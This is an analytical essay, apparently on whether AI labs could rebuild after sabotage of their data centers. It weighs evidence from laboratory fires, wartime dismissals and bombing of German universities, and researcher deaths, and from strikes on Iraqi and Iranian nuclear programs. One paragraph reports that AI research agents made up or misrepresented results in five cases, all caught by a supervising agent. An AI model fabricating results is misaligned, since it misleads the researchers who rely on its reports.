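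Cho and colleagues then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, and kept 456 after checking that they had followed the instructions. All wrote replies to pupils' mistakes, some with one of the guides and others with none. Those given the guide drawn from the experts' behaviour scored closer to the experts than those given the experts' own explanation. Much of what the model had learned from that behaviour concerned how to phrase a reply. The experts evidently used some rules they hadn't managed to describe in interviews.

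The finding supports the idea that better interviewing could put some tacit knowledge into words, but tutoring is an easy case. Each decision took a few sentences, and the dataset had 700 examples. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although experienced tutors checked a sample. A frontier lab makes its most expensive decisions only a few times a year, and may never learn whether a different choice would have been better. The method would probably work best on the thousands of small experiments a lab runs between large ones.

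Labs already keep many of the records this would require. Version-control software stores every change to the code, usually with a short note on its purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's shift from people typing code and documents to agents writing entire files. An agent leaves a transcript of its commands, errors and abandoned approaches, which is a more thorough record of failures than human engineers usually keep.

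Both recent experiments show how much such transcripts can contain. Kirgis and colleagues used theirs to establish within hours when each agent had abandoned its main idea. In *TasteVal*, the human experts had to put every experiment into words. By reading what the experts had done, the researchers found the rule about measuring chance variation before trusting an improvement, which a newcomer could learn in a minute.

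However, transcripts often include a researcher's instruction to an agent but not the reason for it, which may have come up in an unrecorded conversation. They contain little about experiments that an experienced person never considered worth trying. They can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which an agent made up or misrepresented a result, though the agent supervising it caught all five.

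*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) argues that some tacit knowledge is lost when it is made explicit, just as a pianist may stumble when thinking about their fingers. The argument is based on the mathematics of a computer memory sold by a company to which two of the four authors belong, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers. The paper also cites two studies that point to a more practical problem. After AI assistance had become routine, experienced doctors found fewer bowel growths when working without it, and programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without.

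If the same thing happens in AI labs, researchers who leave debugging to agents may never develop the judgment that their predecessors gained from fixing failed runs themselves. More of a lab's know-how would then be in its files and less in its staff. A lab rebuilding after losing its facilities would depend less on its surviving researchers than OpenAI would have when it trained GPT-4, and more on an off-site copy of the code history, transcripts and weights.

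### Skill that needs chips to work

An AI system restored from a copy of its weights at another site will be exactly as skilled after two years in storage, unlike a shipyard's workforce after two years without work. But an AI system can't do any work without chips. An attack that destroyed a lab's data centers would therefore stop its AI researchers even if every file survived, while its human researchers could still read, plan and teach.

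Losing AI assistance could slow the lab considerably. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, an independent evaluation group that examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, the same staff without AI would work at about 1.2 times the old pace, and what now takes a year would take about 20 months.

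That calculation is rough because the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the company withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown how much of the gain would remain if compute were scarce. Anthropic had plenty of compute throughout, so the doubling does not show how much AI would help a lab with very little.

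Even a lab that could run its AI systems would need more chips for the experiments they proposed. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition makes this dependence easy to calculate, because it treats skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on compute:

effective compute for experiments = compute multiplier × compute available

If a lab kept 5 percent of its chips and switched from its best experts to a model with a multiplier of 2.3, its experiments would progress as if it had 11.5 percent. To make up the whole loss it would need a multiplier of 20, and with no chips the product is zero whatever the multiplier. This is a generous calculation, since the experts would have had AI help of their own before the attack. The multiplier also comes from small experiments done one after another on a single chip, and may not hold for a large cluster. Nor does it directly reduce the compute needed for the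 final training run, although better experiments may lead to a more efficient recipe. (How far researchers and compute can replace each other in general is a question for models of the rebuild.)

AI systems may need less experimentation if they reason more between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model do this, it appeared to need about 28 percent less chip time for experiments to reach the same result, though the difference could be chance. The total cost rose by 53 percent because reasoning also uses chips. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best model closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction possible. A lab could skip experiments whose outcomes it could predict, but it would still have to run the others.

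A modest amount of surviving or rented compute would make a large difference, because a team could use it to keep its AI agents working. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, that money would rent 40 chips around the clock. A team of 100 would need about 4,000 chips to run its agents at that rate, or 4 percent of the 100,000 that xAI assembled for Grok 3. The true number is probably lower, since list prices include a profit. The heaviest users would need far more; Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

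With that many chips, a lab could have its agents write code, search old transcripts and prepare for the next training run while it waited for a new data center. It would need extra chips for experiments and vastly more to train a frontier model. It might not need its own chips for the agents if it could pay to use another company's models. Getting that access would be easy if the attack had hit only one lab, but much harder if it had destroyed most of a country's AI chips, since a foreign supplier might refuse to help a rival rebuild.

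## Measured effects of losing scientists and of losing laboratories

Economists have tried to measure how research suffers when a lab loses its scientists but keeps its equipment, or the reverse. Simple comparisons between institutions don't separate the two effects well, because good scientists choose well-equipped institutions and then attract more money for equipment. Economists therefore look for losses that had nothing to do with the quality of the research, such as those caused by a political purge, a bombing raid, a fire or a sudden death.

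The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of the loss = change in output where the loss occurred − change in output at similar places without it

If output falls from 100 papers a year to 80 at damaged laboratories, and from 100 to 95 at comparable undamaged ones, the estimated effect of the damage is a loss of 15 papers a year. Subtracting the second decline from the first removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general funding cut. The method works only if output in the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, so researchers check that it did in the years before the damage.

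### Dismissals and bombing at German and Austrian universities

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) makes the most direct comparison of people and buildings, using records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German and Austrian universities between 1925 and 1980. In 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and it later did the same in Austria. About 15 percent of scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein and Erwin Schrödinger, according to *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012). Some departments lost many scientists, while others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed facilities at some universities and left those in other cities intact.

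The Nazis dismissed scientists based on ancestry and politics, and the bombers did not target departments based on the quality of their chemistry. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that suffered each kind of loss with departments that did not. He reported both results for a 10 percent loss to make them comparable.

He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments differ from one another. If their output follows a bell curve, about two thirds of departments lie within one standard deviation of the average. A drop of 0.2 standard deviations would then move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

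Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and the affected departments were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years later. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to the 48th, and the bombed departments had recovered by 1961. If the effect grows in proportion to the loss, a department would have to lose about 40 percent of its buildings to match the short-run effect of losing 10 percent of its scientists.

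Recovery by 1961 was quick compared with fifty years, but it still came sixteen years after the war ended. Waldinger's post-war data points are about ten years apart, so the departments may have caught up well before 1961. Even eight years would be far too long for a frontier lab, because its rivals would have released several generations of models in that time.

The dismissals of 1933 still affected departments in 1980, when hardly anyone who had lost a post would still have been working. Universities filled the vacancies, but the departments that had lost people hired weaker scientists than they otherwise would have. Good scientists like to work with other good scientists, so one generation's losses made it harder to recruit the next. Waldinger found that dismissing leading scientists reduced output much more than dismissing others, and he attributes this to their importance in attracting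 successful colleagues. Losing a building did not make its replacement worse in this way, since a university with the money and materials could put up one as good or better.

A frontier lab could suffer the same decline after an attack that destroyed its data centers but killed nobody. If its best-known researchers left for employers that still had chips, the lab would find it harder to recruit others, even after it had rebuilt.

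Waldinger also estimated that, in total, the dismissals reduced publications by 33.5 percent and the bombing reduced them by 5.7 percent. The estimates for equal losses of 10 percent are a better guide to how much people matter relative to buildings, because the totals also depend on how many scientists the Nazis dismissed, how much the bombs destroyed and how long each kind of damage lasted. Had the Nazis dismissed half as many people, the total for dismissals would have been much smaller, though each scientist would have been just as valuable.

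Those estimates may still exaggerate the harm to a country as a whole. If a talented chemist in 1950 turned down a depleted department and joined an intact one, the gap between the two departments would grow, and the calculation would count the whole increase as damage, even though the country still had its chemist. In AI, too, a researcher whom one company fails to recruit may join another, so results for single departments apply better to a single lab than to a national program.

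### Laboratory fires, floods and explosions

In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) searched news archives and official records for events that had destroyed research equipment, and found 296 possible cases. They dropped cases from before 1980 or after 2012, and any with trivial damage, signs of carelessness, or casualties among the scientists. They also sent a survey to about 16,000 scientists to fill gaps in the reports. The final sample had 102 events, mostly at well-known institutions in North America and Western Europe. These included fires, floods, technical failures, and attacks by animal rights militants.

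The events damaged the laboratories of 244 lab heads, the senior scientists who run research groups. Baruffaldi and Gaessler matched each with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career and publication record, and followed both for up to twenty years. After the damage, the lab heads published 16 percent fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18 percent fewer when papers are weighted by their journal's standing. That came to about 0.62 fewer papers a year, from an average of nearly four, and their output showed no sign of recovery even after twenty years. The decline was about twice as large for the most cited papers as for those in the bottom half by citations.

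Several details suggest that the loss of equipment caused the decline, rather than stress or bad publicity. Lab heads in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage did not fall behind, and those with damage below $100,000 did not fall behind measurably. The decline appeared in papers that listed the lab head last, a position that usually goes to the person who provided the laboratory and funding, but not in papers that listed the lab head first, which normally means they did most of the work.

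These results seem to contradict Waldinger's finding that departments recovered from bombing. Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain much of the difference by distinguishing generic from specialised equipment. Generic equipment is available from suppliers, and they also include laboratory space and infrastructure in this category. Scientists make specialised equipment themselves for a particular line of research, such as an instrument of their own design, a collection of specimens or a strain of genetically altered mice.

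The table shows the effects on output weighted by journal standing. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so the percentage change is *e* raised to the power of the estimate, minus 1. A laboratory counts as newer if its head had joined the institution more recently than the median.

| What the laboratory lost | Estimate | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Generic equipment only | −0.06 | −6 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
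| At least some specialised equipment | −0.28 | −24 percent |
| Specialised equipment, newer laboratories | −0.40 | −33 percent |
| Specialised equipment, older laboratories | −0.17 | −16 percent |
| Only off-the-shelf equipment, oldest third of laboratories | +0.49 | +63 percent |

The last row describes a small group, so the size of the gain is only a rough estimate. The gain arose because insurance or the university often paid to replace ageing machines with modern ones. One scientist, whose group had also moved to a better-equipped laboratory, reported that the group "came out of it very well".

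The cost of the damage is a poor measure of how much research a laboratory has lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler reproduce newspaper reports of two such fires. In 1993 a fire at a Dallas medical center caused about $800,000 of damage to a laboratory used by some fifteen research groups. The fire affected little data, and officials expected a delay of at least two months. In 1985 a fire at an American marine fisheries laboratory destroyed at most $500,000 worth of equipment but also burned most of 25 years of irreplaceable data on ocean life.

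A small mathematical model helps explain why money could not repair the second kind of loss. In a simplified form:

growth of specialised equipment = share of time spent building × generic equipment

research output = share of time spent producing × productivity of the topic × (specialised equipment)^β

In the model, the number β sets how strongly output depends on specialised equipment, which scientists can't buy. They first build it using generic equipment they purchased, and then rely on what they built. After a fire they have to build again, with less of their career left and with generic equipment that may have aged since they started. They therefore never quite reach the level they would have reached without the fire.

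The model also accounts for the milder losses in older laboratories. A scientist with a large stock of specialised equipment has reason to stay with a fading topic, because changing would make the stock useless. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the productivities of the old topic and the new, *K* and *G* the stocks of specialised and generic equipment, and θ the rate at which things become obsolete, the scientist will switch only if

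*A*₂ ÷ *A*₁ > (1 + θ*K* ÷ *G*)^(β+1)

Suppose θ*K* is half of *G*, and β is 0.5. Changing topics is then worthwhile only if the new topic is at least 84 percent more productive. If a fire destroys all the specialised equipment, *K* is zero and the right-hand side falls to 1, so changing to any more productive topic is worthwhile. The data fit this account fairly well. After the damage, lab heads in older laboratories changed the subjects of their papers and recovered part of what they had lost, while those in newer laboratories kept their subjects and recovered less.

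The evidence that losing generic equipment and losing specialised equipment have different effects is weaker than the evidence for the overall decline. Fewer than 10 percent of the laboratories lost only specialised equipment, so the second row of the table mostly describes people who had lost both kinds, and their damage tended to cost more. Baruffaldi and Gaessler say they can't treat the difference between the groups as causal. However, the pattern held when they controlled for the extent of the damage, and about 35 percent of the laboratories with damage of $100,000 or more had lost only generic equipment.

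Another difference is that Waldinger followed departments, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individual scientists. A department can renovate a building or replace one professor with another whose work doesn't depend on what the bombs destroyed, but a scientist may never get back a collection that took a career to build. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also left out every event with casualties among the scientists, so their study can't show whether people or equipment matter more.

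In the two years after the event, lab heads who lost only generic equipment fell further behind than those who lost specialised equipment, and caught up only later. MAIM's defenders want sabotage to delay a dangerous project for a few years, so this early period matters more to them than whether the project eventually recovers.

### What an AI lab could buy again

Purchased chips fit the definition of generic equipment, since any lab with enough money and a willing supplier can buy them and use them for almost any model. An AI lab's specialised assets are the things it has made itself, mostly by using large amounts of compute and staff time. Most of these are files, whereas in biology many specialised assets are physical or alive and therefore hard to duplicate.

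| Part of an AI program | Can the lab buy it again? | Can it keep a copy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networks and buildings | Yes, if suppliers have enough | No |
| Public text and free software | It can download them again | Yes |
| Filtered datasets and records of human feedback | Only by paying for the work again | Yes |
| Results of past experiments | Only by repeating them | Yes |
| Software tuned to a particular cluster | No | Yes, but it may need changes to run well on other machines |
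| Custom-designed chips | Only if the manufacturer makes more | The designs, but not the chips |

A frontier lab with good backups could therefore avoid most of the specialised losses that did lasting harm in the laboratory study. Backups made a difference in January 2002, when a fire damaged two biology laboratories at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The fire destroyed genetic strains that one of the scientists said had taken 14 years to develop. But the computers holding one laboratory's backup data were in another wing, and the university said that less research had been lost than people had feared, according to a newspaper report that Baruffaldi and Gaessler reproduce.

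A lab without backups would be in much the same position as the marine scientists. Its researchers could recover some experimental results from memory, such as which ideas worked, but probably not the detailed measurements. In the model above, generic equipment determines how fast scientists can build specialised equipment, so a lab with few chips would rebuild its experimental record slowly.

The finding that labs recover from losing generic equipment also depends on their being able to replace it. The biologists wanted incubators and sequencing machines that several companies had in stock, and one biologist expected to be back at work within months. A lab might wait much longer for AI chips if other labs had lost theirs too, and insurers often refuse to pay for war damage. Frontier labs' chips would still be generic, since one batch is as good as another, but the loss could last much longer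 than in the study.

Chips also become obsolete quickly, which would reduce the harm from losing them. A lab that lost three-year-old chips and obtained current ones might end up with more compute for the same electricity, like the old laboratories that gained from a fire. Specialised assets in AI also age quickly. Much of a 2024 lab's experimental record concerned models that nobody would train today, so losing it would do less harm than losing a strain of flies that could support research for decades. Judging by the laboratory study, the harm would be greatest for a lab whose specialised assets were up to date, as a frontier lab's are.

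### Losing a colleague

The departments Waldinger studied lost individual scientists and had working groups broken up at the same time, so his results can't show which caused the damage. Studies of sudden deaths help separate the two effects because they follow the people who had worked with the person who died.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 scientists who had died suddenly while still active in research, from a sample of 10,349 eminent American life scientists. On average, they died at 57 and had 47 co-authors with posts at medical schools. The researchers compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. The co-authors' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent after the death and did not recover.

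If the harm came from losing a practical skill on joint projects, the closest and most recent collaborators should have lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues found that they did lose somewhat more, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Co-authors of stars with good connections to the main public funder did not lose more than others, which counts against the idea that the stars had mainly helped their colleagues to get grants. The loss was greater for people who worked on topics close to the star's own, and for co-authors of the most cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

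Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more ordinary careers by linking American patents to tax records from 1996 to 2012. They found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had the same number of patent applications. They then compared the two groups' collaborators, about 14,000 for one group and 13,000 for the other. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors' total earnings were 4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and their number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 15 percent lower.

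Jaravel and colleagues ran the same test on inventors who had worked for the same employer as the deceased but had never shared a patent with them, and found that disruption of the company could not explain the result. The effect was stronger for close collaborators, and much weaker when the researchers excluded patents that the survivor had shared with the deceased. Survivors had mainly lost the ability to do a certain kind of joint work.

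Jaravel and colleagues call this value team-specific capital, meaning skill and knowledge useful only with particular colleagues. The data favoured the explanation that people learn to work together, which makes a partnership more valuable with each joint project, over the explanation that two people happen to suit each other from the start, which would keep its value about constant. If that is also true of AI researchers, a lab can't recreate an experienced team just by hiring equally good individuals, which may be partly why Meta's expensively assembled group took so long to produce results.

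The two studies of deaths may be compatible, although they give different weight to ideas and to teamwork. An eminent professor may influence dozens of scientists without often working with them, whereas an inventor usually depends on a few partners. Half of the surviving inventors had at most two co-inventors before the death, so many lost at least half of their closest working relationships. A member of a large training team would probably notice the loss of one colleague less.

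An attack on data centers alone would spare both the source of ideas and the team. But the team's value would be lost if its members dispersed, even if they all kept working. Inventors often move in groups, which preserves some of that value. Jaravel and colleagues studied teams that had applied for a patent in 2002, looking at their members' other patents between 1997 and 2007. About 30 percent of these included at least one other member of the 2002 team, as did 22 percent of those that belonged to a different organisation. A government trying to rebuild a damaged program might therefore do better to move a whole group to another domestic lab than to find each researcher a job separately.

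### Universities compared with AI programs

Waldinger's results are encouraging for a lab that keeps its staff and loses its buildings, but it isn't clear how far they apply today. He warns that research has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. Many of his scientists could carry on with a library, a blackboard and a modest laboratory, and a mathematician without an office could prove theorems at home, but AI researchers can't do their main work without chips.

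The size of the loss creates a similar problem. Waldinger's estimate describes what happened when departments lost part of their facilities. Extending it in a straight line, a department that lost everything would drop by only

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 standard deviations

which would take an average department to about the 31st percentile. A frontier lab that lost all its compute would produce no new models at all until it found more. The straight line must therefore break down somewhere before a total loss, and the data on universities don't show where. They are more informative about a lab that lost one data center of several and could move its most important work to the others.

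Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their careers abroad, unlike the weapons scientists whom states have assassinated. The immediate effect on their departments' research was much the same as if they had died. For a country in an AI race, emigration after an attack could be worse than death, because a researcher may join a rival's lab and speed up its program. But emigrants can also write to former colleagues, answer their questions and perhaps return, so the program they left can still use some of their know-how.

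Ukraine may in time provide a more modern comparison. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists produced about 10 percent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 22 percent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction, and about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. These losses coincided with military service, power cuts and lost funding, so the overall fall in papers does not show how much each contributed.

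All of these studies measure a flow of papers or patents, whereas the setback to an AI program depends on when it reaches one goal. A rough conversion is possible if the goal requires a fixed amount of research. A group that works at 82 percent of its old pace, like the average lab head after a disaster, needs

1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22

times as long, so a project that should have taken 24 months would take about 29. For a group at 76 percent, the average after a loss of specialised equipment, it would take between 31 and 32 months.

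This conversion could be wrong in either direction. If one of ten equally productive chemists leaves a university, the other nine still publish their papers. A training run needs every essential task to go well, so if the only person who understood one of those tasks leaves, the whole run may have to wait. But a damaged lab could also move people and chips from minor products to its next model, while a university can't ask its botanists to finish a physicist's experiment. Even a large fall in total research might then delay that model only slightly, provided the lab still had enough chips to train it.

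## Nuclear programs whose facilities were bombed while most of their staff survived

States bomb nuclear facilities to stop a program, which makes these attacks closer to MAIM's hypothetical strikes on data centers than the Allied bombing of German universities, whose crews had no particular wish to stop research there. Most of the scientists usually survive, and what they do next gives some idea of how much people can achieve after losing their equipment. But the cases are hard to interpret, because the outcome also depends on how badly the government still wants a bomb.

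### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France was building for Iraq. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, gives the death toll as ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, so Iraq kept its nuclear scientists. Three months after the strike, Saddam Hussein also brought the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back to the program, having imprisoned him in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Jafar eventually ran the program.

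According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor. Even if all 400 had stayed, they would have made up less than 6 percent of the later staff. The original scientists could lead and train the newcomers, but most of the growth came from Saddam's decision to fund it.

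The new program also needed different skills. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, found that the attack triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Osirak could have produced some plutonium. Without it, the scientists turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had intended Osirak mainly as a place to learn, in case it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not supervise. Some of what the staff had learned about reactors was presumably of little use for enrichment.

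They made up for this partly by buying abroad. Reiter lists centrifuge technology from West Germany and an enrichment facility built by Yugoslavs, among other purchases. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Braut-Hegghammer describes the program as grossly inefficient but judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade after the strike.

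Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier than Braut-Hegghammer does, to an order Saddam gave his scientists in December 1979. His source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability, as Reiter notes, several people dispute. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that there was no real weapons program before the attack, it makes little sense to ask how far the attack set one back.

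### The argument that the strike bought decisive time

Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. Reiter quotes Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, who argued that the delay was just long enough to keep Saddam from ever getting a bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, who made the most detailed case, argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enrichment, where it never overcame problems of supply, science and engineering.

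The size of this delay depends on how quickly Osirak would have produced plutonium. Reiter collected estimates of about 1 kilogram a year from the CIA, 2 from the Iraqis, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. The most sophisticated kind of bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so

years to produce enough for one bomb = 5 ÷ kilograms produced per year

This gives five years on the CIA's figure and less than eight months on Israel's. Both assume that Iraq could have hidden the work. Reiter thinks it could not, since making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians. France could then have cut off the fuel. He also argues that even with the reactor, Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991, because its weapon design still had too many problems.

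*Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (The Independent, 2021) reports that the US State Department's intelligence branch assessed Israel's raid in August 1981. The branch wrote that the raid had set Iraq back "temporarily" by limiting its access to material and technical help, but warned that it might also have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons.

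Pollack's argument also relies on luck. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and Fields thinks Iraq could very possibly have had a weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. Iraq failed to get one because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. MAIM's defenders would need a more dependable way to use the time sabotage gained, such as the verifiable arrangement that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

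### Iraq after 1991

Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 but missed much of the program, because their commanders did not know about all of its facilities. United Nations inspectors then found the program and dismantled it by destroying or removing equipment, taking away the enriched uranium and seizing documents. Most of the scientists stayed in Iraq.

Iraq never rebuilt its nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. The group concluded that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had declined steadily after 1991 and that the scientists' expertise had decayed.

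Some of the explicit knowledge had also survived. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge work, kept drawings and sample parts buried in his garden until he handed them to the Americans in 2003. So for twelve years Iraq had many of its experts and at least some of its designs, much as an AI lab with good backups would after losing its data centers. Iraq had far more people with experience in 1991 than in 1981, but in 1981 Saddam could spend billions and buy equipment abroad. After 1991, sanctions made both much harder.

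Iraq's case is strong evidence that surviving expertise is not enough to rebuild a program, but it does not show which of the other things Iraq lacked mattered most. Inspections cannot be the whole explanation, because Iraq did not restart the program during the almost four years that inspectors were away after December 1998. Sanctions cut off money and materials throughout, and Saddam wanted them lifted, so he had a reason not to be caught rebuilding. A frontier lab in a country that had not lost a war would face nothing like this combination of constraints, although a shortage of chips alone might stop it from rebuilding.

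### Estimates of the damage to Iran

Iran knew much more about enrichment in 2025 than Iraq ever had. It built its own centrifuges and was running more than a hundred cascades, each a group of roughly 160 to 180 linked centrifuges. Israel began bombing the program on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in about a week later. Israel also killed more than a dozen leading scientists, but most of the workforce survived.

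Estimates of the setback soon ranged from months to many years. The table draws on Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) and on *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* from CSIS, an American policy research center.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the program |
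| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Months | Time to resume some enrichment |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, independent arms control experts | A year | Time to build a weapon |
| Pentagon | One to two years | Setback to the program |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Years | Time to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |

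Several of these estimates could be right at once, because they concern different goals. Grossi said a few cascades could be running within months. Three cascades would be less than 3 percent of what Iran had before, so he could be right even if a full recovery took years. CSIS makes a similar distinction between building one weapon, which might use surviving uranium and machines, and rebuilding a whole network of plants and laboratories.

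Assumptions about expertise account for part of the remaining disagreement. Grossi based his estimate on the "industrial and technological capabilities" that Iran still had. Acton and Lewis assumed that Iranian engineers could restart the surviving centrifuges and make new ones. Gabbard's estimate was about replacing buildings, and public accounts of it do not mention who would do the work. In Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), an Israeli military commander who had helped plan the killing of the scientists said that knowledge was "the core asset" of any weapons program and that the deaths were a major setback. The head of Iran's nuclear agency said in the same program that the deaths had had "zero impact", and both men had obvious reasons for their claims.

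CSIS expects Iran's technical knowledge to survive and thinks the country could replace the scientists it lost over time. But it suggests that fear of assassination and distrust of colleagues could make it harder to recruit people for a secret program, so surviving experts may still be unavailable.

### What survived besides people

The shorter estimates also depended on materials. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further to 90 percent. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60 percent has two other atoms for every three of uranium-235. Iran had therefore already done nearly all the separation work needed to reach 90 percent.

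Enriched uranium therefore stores past work, somewhat as a checkpoint stores past computation. It can survive the loss of the plant that made it and shorten the work that remains. Unlike a checkpoint, it cannot be copied, and a country that cannot reach its stock cannot use it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) reports the IAEA's assessment that a little over 200 kilograms of enriched uranium were underground at Isfahan, where American missiles had hit the tunnel entrances.

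Iran probably also kept some equipment. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, and Iran could have made more machines than it installed at the sites inspectors visited. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that a reserve of uninstalled parts could support a rapid rebuild. If Iran has such a reserve, a quick recovery would be weak evidence of what engineers could do with their knowledge alone. But the Arms Control Association argues that removing Iran's uranium would not end the risk, because Iran would still know how to make centrifuges and enrich more.

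### The 2026 war and the latest assessments

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, beginning the war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers. Nuclear sites were not the main target. Thorpe (2026) summarises a discussion at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, whose president explained that the earlier strikes had largely succeeded in disrupting enrichment and blocking access to the buried uranium. One of the president's colleagues added that Iranian scientists had become much better at enrichment since the 2015 nuclear deal.

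In early May, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) gives more of the figures from the Reuters report. The agencies had estimated three to six months before the strikes of June 2025 and about nine months to a year afterwards. Subtracting the low figure from the low and the high from the high gives the same setback:

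9 − 3 = 6 months and 12 − 6 = 6 months

Two months of further war had added nothing to it.

These estimates describe how quickly the surviving people and materials could produce a bomb once Iran decided to build one, and there is no public evidence that it has decided to. The unchanged estimate also suggests that the agencies think Iran came no closer to a bomb in the roughly ten months after the first strikes, although it still had most of its experts throughout that time.

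Some work has continued. Frontline's partners at The Washington Post found satellite evidence of tunnelling and new security walls in 2025 at an underground site where Iran says it will assemble centrifuges. Former senior intelligence and security officials told Ynet in July 2026 that Iran still had enriched uranium, advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild (*There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear*).

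No outsider has been able to check these assessments at the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors see. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist, says that the strikes delayed the program significantly but that Iran could still rebuild it. The latest public American estimate appears to be the one reported in May, of nine months to a year.

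### A study of sixteen attacks

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to generalise about such attacks. As they explain in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they first listed every known strike on a nuclear facility since 1941. They then assessed the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, treating peacetime and wartime attacks separately.

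One study found that peacetime attacks had delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or because the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. But the study had only two peacetime cases, Osirak and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Scholars still dispute the effect of the Osirak attack. Syria did not rebuild, but it had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011.

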